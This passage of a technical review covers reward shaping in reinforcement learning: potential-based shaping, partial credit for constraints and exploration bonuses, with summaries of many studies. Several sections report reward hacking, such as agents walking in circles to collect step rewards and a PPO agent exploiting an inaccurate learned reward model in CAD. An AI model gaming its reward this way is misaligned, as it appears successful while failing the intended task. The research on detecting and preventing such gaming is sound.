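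$$\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l F_{t+l}=-\Phi(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 1}\lambda^{l-1}\gamma^{l}\,\Phi(s_{t+l}).$$

At λ = 1 the second term vanishes and only the baseline is left. Below 1, the potentials of later states also remain, and unlike the baseline they depend on the action. In the two-point example, the bottom middle cell leads to a potential of 6 and the top right corner to 4. This difference of 2 counts in full at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.95, a common setting, it adds only 0.1, plus similarly small contributions from later states. The potentials of later states also give the bottom left dead end its undeserved lead over the middle left cell.

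The effect also lasts only until the critic has learned V − Φ instead of V. Its predictions then cancel the shaping rewards, and each δ is what it would have been without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the match is exact only if final states have zero potential, the algorithm handles time limits correctly, and nothing rescales the rewards during training.

While the effect lasts, a good potential could help a great deal. Suppose Φ is 1 for every arrangement that can still become a full solution and 0 for every dead end. This is the return that the best policy would get from each state, which Ng and colleagues suggested approximating. A first point in the centre of the 3 × 3 grid then earns −1 immediately, and any other first point earns 0. With λ = 0 and a critic that still predicts zero everywhere, the agent learns to avoid the centre without any successes. With full returns,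 it needs successful episodes to discover that the centre is worse by 1/42.

Such a potential is hard to obtain, though. A program that could compute it for the 11 × 11 grid could solve the puzzle without training an agent, by placing each point wherever Φ stays at 1.

### Shaping as a starting guess

An older result about a different family of algorithms fits this picture. Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and corrects it after each step by a fraction of the error

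$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) appears in the first learner's error because of the shaping reward and in the second's because of the starting values. Given the same experience, both learners therefore always make the same corrections to their estimates.

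The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, because Φ(s) raises the estimate for every action in that state by the same amount. Shaping is then equivalent to starting with a guess about how good each state is. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks without further proof, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for it unrealistically strict.

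Initial value estimates can still matter a great deal in Q-learning. Wiewiora recalls that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need exponential time to find a goal for the first time. Estimates that are too high reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic tasks, because an action's estimate falls when the agent tries it, which leads the agent to try other actions. In PPO the effect is less direct, because a separate policy output chooses the actions and the critic's initial estimates affect behaviour only through later updates.

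Requiring the potential to be zero at final states limits exploration further. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that failed episodes then have the same return however close they came to the goal, so shaping gives no lasting incentive to approach it. To speed up learning, the paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials and gives up the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

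### Scale and offset

The guarantee holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Bahrpeyma's review separates proofs that shaping is safe, meaning it preserves the best policies, from proofs that it is beneficial. Questions about safety have well-established answers, but there are few proofs of benefit, and each covers particular constructions. In one, from 2003, Laud and DeJong measured how many decisions separate an action from an informative reward. They proved that when this number is small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical part of the task rather than the whole task.

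Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning depends heavily on details that the proof that shaping preserves the best policy does not cover. They gave a Q-learning agent on a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, which is the best achievable return from each cell. The agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps when all its value estimates started at 1 or at −1. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to settle, and starting them at 0.01 fixed this delay.

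The reason lies in the first update. If every estimate starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, a newly tried action looks better than the untried ones only if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. Müller and Kudenko meet this condition by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones:

$$\Phi_b(s)=\Phi(s)+\frac{b}{\gamma-1},\qquad b=(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}-r,$$

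where r is the ordinary reward per step. This adds b to every reward but the last and leaves the ranking of policies alone. They tested it on a grid with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, using the distance to the goal as the basis for the potential and averaging over five runs. With a reward only at the goal, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps when b matched the formula, and with none of the other values they tried.

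With a reward of −1 per step and starting estimates of 0, the matching value is b = 1, which lowers the potential of every non-final state by 20. Final states keep a potential of zero, so the last step of an episode earns a bonus of about 20, even if the episode ended only because time ran out. Setting b = 1 produced erratic results, with some runs learning very quickly and others getting stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

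Müller and Kudenko then repeated the test, with ten runs per setting, using a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the network solved the task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1, and it did best with 1, as the formula predicts. In a pole-balancing task, offsets of zero or below sped up learning, while positive offsets kept performance close to zero.

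An offset cannot correct a potential that is too large. For a reward of 1 at the goal and starting estimates of 0, the conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. The free-cell count exceeds this limit. Just before the last placement of a full solution on the 3 × 3 grid, one cell is free, so completing the grid gives a shaped reward of 1 − 1 = 0. The last placement after a dead end, when no cells are free, also gives 0. Dividing the count by 9 raises the shaped reward for completing the grid to 8/9.

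With positive potentials and γ < 1, shaping also penalizes any increase in potential smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. For example, at γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 100, a one-unit increase gives a shaping reward of −0.01.

### Tests with PPO

Müller and Kudenko used forms of Q-learning in all their experiments. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested proper potential-based shaping with PPO at λ = 0.95, on the same two 9 × 9 tasks where the agents with the careless bonus had failed. They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the length of the shortest open path. The agent saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it, and each setting had ten runs of 3 million steps. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeds every time from the start.

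| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped where the unshaped agent had trouble finding the gap. It was computed from the full map, so it also gave the agent information it could not observe itself. The straight-line potential was also guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but it gave no clear benefit in any of the four settings.

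Shaping made results worse in the bottom row. The loss with the straight-line potential was statistically clear. The average loss was larger with the shortest-path potential, but it came mostly from three of ten runs that never learned, and it could have been chance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that small positive rewards for standing still had trapped these agents in loops, so they raised the potential by 1 to make standing still costly. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

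Entering the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0, so it resembles violating a hard constraint. Shaping made this more common early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of training episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. This happened because final states have zero potential and both potentials were negative everywhere else, so a fatal step raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava gave a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best safe step gave only about 0.12. The difference cancels over the whole episode, and lava is never the best choice, but an algorithm with λ below 1 gives extra weight to the immediate reward.

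The choice of λ may also explain a disappointing result with an ideal potential. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO to trade in a simulated market whose best policy is known from a formula. They used the exact value of each state under that policy as Φ and compared five shaped runs with five unshaped ones that had the same initial weights and market data. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the gain was not reliable. Single-step rewards also became about 75% more variable.

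Wong and Campajola used γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, so the potential of the next state enters the advantage estimate with a weight of only 0.01. By the baseline argument, even perfect guidance should then help little. Their task has a dense, noisy reward, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in five pairs of runs. Still, a lack of good potentials cannot explain the result.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

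Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, avoid designing a potential altogether. They set Φ to η times the agent's current estimate of each state's value, so that the potential improves as the agent learns. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, and they therefore prove separately that Q-learning with a table converges if

$$-1<\eta<\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

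For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. Adamczyk and colleagues tested values of η from 0.5 to 10, well outside the proven range, on 40 Atari games. They trained a deep Q-network for 10 million steps with five random seeds per setting. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and by more than 100% in five, but fell in six. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level.

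These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the game-by-game comparison uses whichever of the six non-zero values of η scored best in each game. The gains may also not come entirely from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple value-learning rule, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Setting η = 2, which did best overall, therefore effectively triples the learning rate. The deep network follows a more complicated rule, but faster updates could explain part of its improvement.

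The method has another weakness when the reward is all-or-nothing. Before its first success, an agent has seen only returns of 0, so its estimates differ between states only because of the network's random starting weights. The potential then contains no more information about dead ends than those estimates do.

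## Partial credit for partly satisfied constraints

With partial credit, an invalid arrangement that satisfies most of the constraints earns more than one that breaks most of them, whereas potential-based shaping gives a failed episode nothing extra for coming close to success. Partial credit therefore gives the training algorithm something to learn from when full successes are rare. But the invariance theorem no longer applies, so the reward may again favour reliable near misses over occasional successes.

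### Grading a near miss

The simplest score is a count. *Informed Masking* (2026) rewards a language model with the share of empty Sudoku cells it fills correctly.

A count of satisfied constraints treats a constraint that is off by 1 like one that is off by 100. A distance-based score first measures the error x, how far a constraint is from holding, and then converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Two such conversions are

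$$\exp(-\alpha x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+w\ln(1+x)}.$$

*ScopeIF* (2026), which trains language models to follow several instructions at once, uses the exponential. The other formula comes from a search for string-theory models, described below, whose authors call it a log-barrier score. With α and w set to 1, the two behave very differently for large errors:

| Error | Exponential score | Log-barrier score |
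|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.29 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.18 |

An agent that reduces an error from 100 to 10 gains almost nothing under the exponential score, but 0.12 under the log-barrier score.

The designer also has to combine the constraints into one score. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026) compared several ways of doing this on 3,893 partly correct solutions to geometry problems. When each constraint was scored separately, 97% of the solutions received a total between 0.1 and 0.9, a range wide enough to rank them. A score based on a single squared error over all constraints was close to zero for 60% of them, because one badly broken constraint can outweigh the rest.

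When constraints are scored separately, several near misses can earn more reward in total than one satisfied constraint. *ScopeIF* prevents this by keeping the reward between m/k and (m + 1)/k when m of k constraints hold. With four out of five satisfied, the reward is at least 0.8 and below 1, which is still high for a failed attempt if the task requires all five.

### Violations and moves

On the 3 × 3 grid, the number of violations is a poor guide to the number of moves that would repair an arrangement:

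```
one violation     two violations

. ● ●             . . ●
● ● .             ● ● ●
● . ●             ● ● .
```

Moving the centre point of the right-hand grid to the top middle cell gives a full solution, while the left-hand grid needs two moves. Yet the left-hand grid scores higher, because the score is the share of the eight lines without three points, which is 0.875 on the left and 0.75 on the right. Of the 20 six-point grids with exactly one violation, twelve are one move from a solution and eight are two moves away, but all 20 get the same score.

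The gap can be much wider on the 11 × 11 grid. An arrangement of 22 points with a single collinear triple scores 0.9994, because 1,539 of its 1,540 triples are non-collinear. Moving one point repairs it only if the other 21 all belong to the same full solution. By a rough estimate that treats the 1,120 solutions as unrelated, a random arrangement of 22 points shares about ten points with the closest solution. A near miss that resembles the solutions no more than a random arrangement does would therefore be about 12 moves away from one. Nobody has counted how many near misses are this far from a solution.

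The agent can't move points, so training depends on whether the score favours the right placements. Suppose the agent places points at random and its reward is the share of lines that don't contain three points at the end. For the first point, the advantage is +0.015 for the middle cell of a side, −0.007 for a corner and −0.030 for the centre. These are exactly 1.25 times the advantages under the all-or-nothing reward. For this first point, partial credit correctly favours cells that lie on few lines.

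Partial credit can favour the wrong placement two moves later. The grid from the discussion of free cells has points in the top left corner and at the right end of the middle row. Adding a third point in the bottom right corner keeps a full solution possible, while adding it in the bottom left corner creates a dead end. If the agent fills the rest at random, the bottom right corner leads to 1.9 violations on average and the bottom left corner to 1.75, compared with an average of 1.77 over all seven free choices. The expected update therefore favours the dead end and discourages the correct placement. An all-or-nothing reward would favour the correct placement and discourage the dead end, because the correct placement leads to success one time in 20 and the dead end never does.

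### Constraints that an agent can learn one at a time

Partial credit works best when the constraints are nearly independent. Suppose there are k of them, the agent satisfies constraint i with probability $q_i$, and improving one does not affect the others. The expected return is $p=q_1q_2\cdots q_k$ under an all-or-nothing reward and the average of the $q_i$ under partial credit. A small improvement in $q_i$ changes them at the rates

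$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial q_i}=\prod_{j\ne i}q_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1k.$$

With ten constraints and every $q_i$ at 0.5, the rate is 0.002 under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.1 under partial credit, so partial credit gives a signal about 50 times as strong. With every $q_i$ at 0.95, the all-or-nothing rate is 0.63, more than six times the rate under partial credit. It therefore makes sense to combine partial credit, which helps more early in training, with a bonus for full success, which helps more later.

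Yip, Mininno and Shiu (2026), in *Exploring Line Bundle Standard Models with Transformers*, used this combination to train a PPO agent to search for string-theory models. String theory adds six small dimensions of space to the familiar three, and the particles in a model depend partly on the shape of these dimensions. For each shape, the agent fills a table of whole numbers with five columns and between 4 and 15 rows. It chooses the entries of four columns one by one, from −8 to 8. The fifth column follows from the others because every row must add up to zero. The finished table has to meet four further conditions:

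| Condition | Requirement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly cancellation | certain totals stay within limits set by the shape | average excess |
| Poly-stability | certain matrices have both positive and negative entries | how far they fall short of this |
| Three families of particles | a sum equals an exact target | distance from the target |
| No exotic particles | several numbers lie in a fixed range | total distance outside the range |

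The reward arrives only when the table is complete. It is the sum of four log-barrier scores, one for each error and each with a weight of 1, plus 5 if every condition holds. A table with a basic defect, such as a column of zeros, gets 0, and repeating a recent table halves the reward. A new valid table gets 9, while one whose only fault is missing the exact target by 1 gets about 3.6.

Yip and colleagues also tried changing the weights during training. When they drew new random weights for each batch, the agent failed to learn any of the conditions. They then tracked how often the agent met each condition and gave the most weight to the one it failed most often. With this method, a single batch could set off a runaway increase in one weight, and the agent then struggled to learn the other conditions. Equal weights gave the most consistent learning in these tests, which used shapes with five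 rows.

The main experiment covered 54 shapes, with five random seeds per shape and 10 million episodes per seed. Results varied widely, as four of the shapes show. Tables that differ only in the labelling of rows or columns count as the same in the last column.

| Shape (catalogue number) | Rows | Seeds that found solutions | Solutions | Different after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7487 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 146,098 | 306 |
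| 7862 | 4 | 5 of 5 | 1,623 | 3 |
| 7245 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 1,206 | 76 |
| 7800 | 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 | 2 |

The seed also mattered on large shapes. On one with 15 rows, runs with the first five seeds found 846 solutions in total, and runs with five more seeds found 38,782. None of these tables is a finished model of physics, because each must also meet conditions that the agent did not train on. For shape 7487, 18,727 of the 146,098 solutions passed the next test.

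The agent learned the conditions in stages, even though they had equal weights. It learned anomaly cancellation and poly-stability early, but valid tables began to appear only when it started to hit the exact target for the three families, so exact targets seem to be the hard part. For shapes with few solutions, Yip and colleagues found solutions by removing the target from the reward and having an exact solver change the agent's tables as little as possible to meet it.

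The study shows that partial credit can lead PPO to valid results, but not that the agent needed it, because Yip and colleagues did not train an agent on the bonus alone. The best seed for shape 7487 found one new solution for about every 160 episodes. That rate is plenty for a search, where a program can check each table and discard the failures, but it would be useless in a task where every failure does damage.

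### Settling for near misses

An agent can also get stuck on outputs that earn only partial credit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a softmax policy that chooses among complete outputs, each with its own adjustable score. With exact gradients, an output's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

Suppose a near miss has probability 0.1 and reward 0.5, and full success has probability 0.001 and reward 1. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many outputs with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.051. The near miss's score then grows at 0.1 × 0.449, or 0.045, while full success's score grows at 0.001 × 0.949, or 0.00095. The near miss gains probability so fast that full success becomes less likely, even though its own score is also rising. If the near miss earned 0, full success would become more likely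 from the start.

Shang and colleagues show that this delay, relative to training in which the near miss earns the lowest possible reward, can be arbitrarily long if the initial probability of full success is small enough. Exact gradients overstate how well that alternative would work in practice, because an agent that learns from samples gets no signal from successes it never sees.

They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 only if both were satisfied. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were similar, it tended to learn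 both with either reward. But for some pairs with unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed to do so with the all-or-nothing reward.

The No-Three-in-Line agent already received partial credit, because each further violation lowered its reward by 11. During training on the 11 × 11 grid, it probably produced grids with one violation far more often than perfect ones, which is the situation the theorem describes.

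*AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests partial credit directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles from images. It compares a reward for partly correct grids with a reward for exactly correct ones. The training schedule favoured puzzles that the model could already solve some of the time. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved.

| Grid | Before reinforcement learning | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
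|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 49% | 59% | 89% |
| 6 × 6 | 7% | 13% | 65% |
| 9 × 9 | 2% | 0% | 22% |

Li and colleagues explain that partial credit reinforces answers that look right locally but break the puzzle as a whole. GRPO, which they used for training, can amplify this effect because of how it scales advantages. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven have half the cells right, and one has slightly more. That one gets an advantage of √7, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get under an all-or-nothing reward.

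If the score counts correct cells, this result can't be explained by a mismatch between the number of violations and the number of moves needed to fix them, because each puzzle has a single solution and the score shows exactly how many cells still have to change. But a model that guesses more cells correctly may be no closer to making the deductions that solve the whole puzzle.

The comparison is limited because the partial-credit figures appear to come from a single run. Li and colleagues repeated only plain GRPO and their main method with several seeds. Their schedule also helps the all-or-nothing reward by keeping successes common. In contrast, *DiffThinker* (2025) used cell-by-cell accuracy as its Sudoku reward because its starting models were weak and succeeded too rarely to learn enough from an all-or-nothing reward.

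In *Beyond Interpolation* (2025), agents that earned a reward only for solving a logic puzzle learned slowly and performed poorly. Under the replacement reward, an agent earns credit only when it reaches a state more similar to the solution than its best state so far. It therefore can't collect the same reward twice by undoing a step and repeating it, as the simulated cyclist did by riding in circles. A variant measures similarity without counting any part of the puzzle that currently violates a rule.

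Partial credit sometimes makes little difference to final performance. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO on instructions with several constraints. Judging by their names, GRPO-All rewards only complete satisfaction and GRPO-Rate rewards the share of constraints met. GRPO-All satisfied every constraint in 88.3% of cases and GRPO-Rate in 89.1%. The initial model already did so in 57.3% of cases, so both versions had many successes to learn from. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent turns a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly without rewards for turning in the right direction, but reached the same final performance.

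These tasks differ in how a near miss becomes a success. A crystal nearly in position needs only a few more turns in the same direction, and the string-theory agent could keep satisfying the conditions it had learned while it worked on the next. On the 11 × 11 grid, improving a near miss may require a different opening, so rewarding near misses can strengthen habits the agent has to give up. Partial credit is still worth trying there if the agent never succeeds. One untested option is to reduce it once the agent starts producing perfect grids.

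### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Partial credit fails in a different way when the score is inaccurate. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in software for engineering drawings. These drawings combine points, lines and curves with constraints such as "these two lines are parallel". A drawing is fully constrained when the constraints fix every part in place. Too few constraints leave parts free to move, and too many can conflict.

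Casey and colleagues first trained a second model to predict how well a set of constraints would work, and used its predictions as the reward for PPO. The predicted score rose steadily while the true share of fully constrained curves fell. The reward model was trained on too few examples of over-constrained drawings, and it was not updated during PPO training. As the agent tried new combinations of constraints, it found some that the reward model scored too highly.

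They then took the reward directly from a constraint solver, which made it accurate. But PPO received it only after the agent had produced the whole set of constraints. Most episodes scored low or near the middle, and training collapsed.

The version that worked also used the solver. A valid set of constraints received a reward equal to the share of fully constrained curves plus the share of fully constrained points, minus 0.25 if the drawing became distorted. A conflicting or unsolvable set received −1. The solver then added the constraints one at a time, and each constraint that caused a problem received its own penalty. Casey and colleagues replaced PPO with simpler algorithms that don't use a critic. The best of these was RLOO, which compares the reward for each of eight attempts at the same drawing with the average reward of the other seven.

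The model trained with RLOO fully constrained 93% of drawings, compared with 34% for the model it started from, whose last stage of training had used only good examples. Both the algorithm and the feedback changed, so it is unclear how much the graded score contributed to the gain. The partial measures also overstated success somewhat, since only 84% of the results were fully constrained, undistorted and free of conflicts.

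Designers and language models can also make mistakes when they write the score themselves. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for PPO agents in small grid worlds. In one grid world, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

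To repair such functions, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes. If its average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20%, the program warned the language model that the agent might be collecting rewards without completing the task. The language model then revised its function, up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten seeds after full training.

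| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |

Much of the improvement came from the revision prompt's general list of common mistakes rather than from its warnings. With the list but no warnings, success was 88% on DoorKey-8×8 and 71% on KeyCorridor, compared with 69% and 12% with neither. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the same list before their first attempt. Revision still raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

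LavaGap comes closest to a task with a hard constraint, because the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap. In this task, both versions of the generated reward did worse on average than no added reward.

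## Exploration bonuses and intrinsic motivation

Potentials and partial credit both rely on a designer who can tell promising failures from hopeless ones. An exploration bonus needs no such judgement, because it pays the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen, whatever they turn out to be worth. The reward at each step becomes

$$r_t+\beta\,b_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $b_t$ is the bonus and β is its weight. The bonus is an *intrinsic* reward, which means that it depends on the agent's own experience and not on success at the task.

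Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, exploration bonuses don't cancel out over an episode, so they can change the policy even when every episode in a batch has failed. They can also change which policy is best.

### Measuring novelty

The simplest bonus uses visit counts:

$$b(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two rooms, and neither has ever produced a reward. It has visited the left room 100 times and the right room 4 times, so the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5. If the policy picks each room half the time, the average bonus is 0.3, and with β = 1 the right room has an advantage of +0.2 and the left room −0.2. Without the bonus, both advantages would be zero. The difference disappears once the agent has visited both rooms equally often.

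Exact counts are useless if states almost never repeat. A *pseudo-count* replaces them with an estimate from a program that predicts what the agent will observe. Let ρ be the probability the program assigns to an observation, and ρ′ the probability it assigns after seeing that observation once more. If both were plain frequencies, $\hat N/n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(n+1)$, solving for the count would give

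$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a small predictor for four possible observations. After t observations, it gives probability (N + 1)/(t + 4) to one that has occurred N times. If an observation has occurred twice in six, its probability ρ is 0.3, and one more occurrence would raise it to ρ′ = 4/11. These values give a pseudo-count of 3 and a bonus of 1/√3, or about 0.58. A predictor that generalises also raises its probability for similar observations, so a state can have a high pseudo-count on its first visit.

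Visit counts can also be estimated with coin flips, as *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does for language models. Each time the agent visits a state, the program draws a random +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the draw from the state. The network's best prediction is the average of the draws so far, and the expected square of that average after N visits is 1/N. For example, if four visits give +1, −1, +1 and +1, the average is 0.5 and its square is 1/4. The square from a single set of draws can be far from 1/N, so *Count Counts* flips 20 coins per visit to reduce the error.

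Other bonuses pay for prediction errors. The *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state and the action:

$$b=\lVert f(\phi(s),a)-\phi(s')\rVert^2.$$

Here φ(s) is a learned summary of the state. The program trains φ by having a second network predict the agent's action from the summaries of two successive states. This favours features that the agent can influence.

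*Random network distillation* (RND) computes a bonus from two networks, without predicting the future. One network, g, has random weights that never change. The other, h, learns to reproduce g's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error, $\lVert h(s)-g(s)\rVert^2$, which tends to be small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones.

### Results on games and mazes

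These methods became known through Atari games with very rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must complete a long, precise sequence of actions before earning any reward, and random play almost never does so. Bonuses raised scores on this game and a few like it, but the gains did not carry over to Atari games in general. Taiga and co-authors compared pseudo-counts, ICM, RND and a method that adds noise to the network's weights. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) reports that none of these methods outperformed an agent that explores only by occasionally taking a random action.

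Kayal and colleagues used PPO to compare four exploration methods on four small grid worlds, with 40 million frames and five seeds per setting. The methods were visit counts, ICM, a reward for policy entropy, and DIAYN, which first trains a set of distinguishable behaviours without any task reward. When the agent saw the grid as a short list of symbols, visit counts worked best on every task. On the hardest task, which required finding a key and opening a door in a 16 × 16 grid, plain PPO, the entropy reward and DIAYN all performed poorly.

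The ranking changed when the agent saw the same grids as images. The program could no longer count states directly, so it compressed each image into a short code and counted the codes. This version performed poorly on most tasks because the codes left out important details. The entropy reward, which does not depend on recognising states, performed better.

Cho and Tran blame some of the weakness of bonuses on adding them to the task reward. The sum can hide a rare success behind a large or changing bonus. Their algorithm, intrinsic reward policy optimization (IRPO), keeps the two apart:

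1. It makes several copies of the current policy, one for each intrinsic reward.
2. Each copy takes five gradient steps on its own intrinsic reward and ignores the task.
3. The algorithm measures the task return of each copy and computes the policy gradient for the task reward there.
4. It carries these gradients back through the five steps with the chain rule and updates the original policy, giving more weight to copies with higher task returns.

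The original policy moves to a place from which five steps of exploration lead to success. The algorithm finally outputs the best copy after those steps.

Cho and Tran compared IRPO with five baselines on nine tasks with sparse rewards, mostly mazes, using ten seeds per task. IRPO had the best final performance on seven tasks, and one or two baselines matched it on the other two. A recent version of RND, built on PPO, hardly improved on plain PPO in the three discrete mazes and failed completely at moving a robot arm to a target. IRPO needed more samples than PPO on several tasks, including the three with a simulated four-legged robot.

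The intrinsic rewards in these tests pushed the agent towards distant parts of the maze, which helps when the goal is far away. With random intrinsic rewards, IRPO did worse in one maze and about equally well in another. IRPO also needs at least one copy to reach the task reward, because otherwise all the gradients in step 3 are zero.

Later updates may also erase the behaviour that led a policy to an area, because the area's bonus shrinks as it becomes familiar. PC-PG (Agarwal et al., 2020) keeps its earlier policies and uses them to start new episodes from the places they reached. The number of samples it needs is guaranteed to be at most polynomial in the number of states, but while a maze has a manageable number of states, a grid of points has an enormous one.

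### When the task reward makes a bonus redundant

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, varied only the task reward to test when an exploration bonus helps. In their main task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore has to try tiles, remember which ones failed and avoid them on its next attempt.

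They used two bonuses that start afresh in every episode. The first, E3B, is

$$b_t=\phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t),\qquad C_{t-1}=\sum_{i<t}\phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where φ(o) is a list of features of the current observation. If every tile had its own feature, this would reduce to 1/(n + λ) for a tile the agent had already visited n times in the episode. The second, NovelD, pays only on the first visit in an episode, and only if the new observation is sufficiently more novel than the previous one.

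Malegaonkar and colleagues trained PPO agents with six network types for 20 million steps, with ten seeds each. The table gives success rates for GatedDeltaNet, one of the networks with memory.

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| The same as the first row, plus 0.1 for each step of progress | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
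| The same as the first row, plus a tiny reward for returning to known tiles | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The second row is the most relevant to hard constraints. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty for leaving it does not change the best policy. But without a bonus, every type of network ended with a success rate of zero. The agents stayed on known safe tiles until the 128 steps ran out, much like the passive agents that large penalties produce elsewhere. Either bonus got agents with memory to explore again, even though NovelD's bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per step.

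In the third row, the task reward already teaches the agent the path. E3B did not help GatedDeltaNet there, and it lowered the success of the other four memory networks. For a GRU, an older type, success fell from 0.31 to 0.18. In the fourth row, frequent rewards for returning to known tiles taught the agent nothing useful, so a frequent reward does not by itself make a bonus unnecessary.

A bonus also can't replace a missing ability. Under the first reward, either bonus raised the GRU only from 0.14 to 0.18. A network without memory fell from 0.06 to zero with E3B, since it forgot whatever it discovered. In another task, the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols shown on a fixed schedule. It had nothing to explore, and neither bonus made a meaningful difference.

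The No-Three-in-Line agent also had a frequent reward. It learns from the +1 and −10 which placements break the rule, just as an agent learns the path from the progress reward, but it gets no immediate signal about which valid placements lead to dead ends. A bonus might therefore be redundant for learning the rule but could still help the agent learn to avoid dead ends.

### New observations can be uninformative

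An agent that perfectly maximises a novelty bonus may still learn less than it could. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes, and it can hear the alarm in both. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. *Play* keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and random colours according to a rule the agent already knows.

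Inspection is the better choice for learning. An agent that has inspected the machine can imitate the display with coin flips, so it has missed nothing by not playing. If it plays instead, it can't tell whether a silent alarm will sound later or never.

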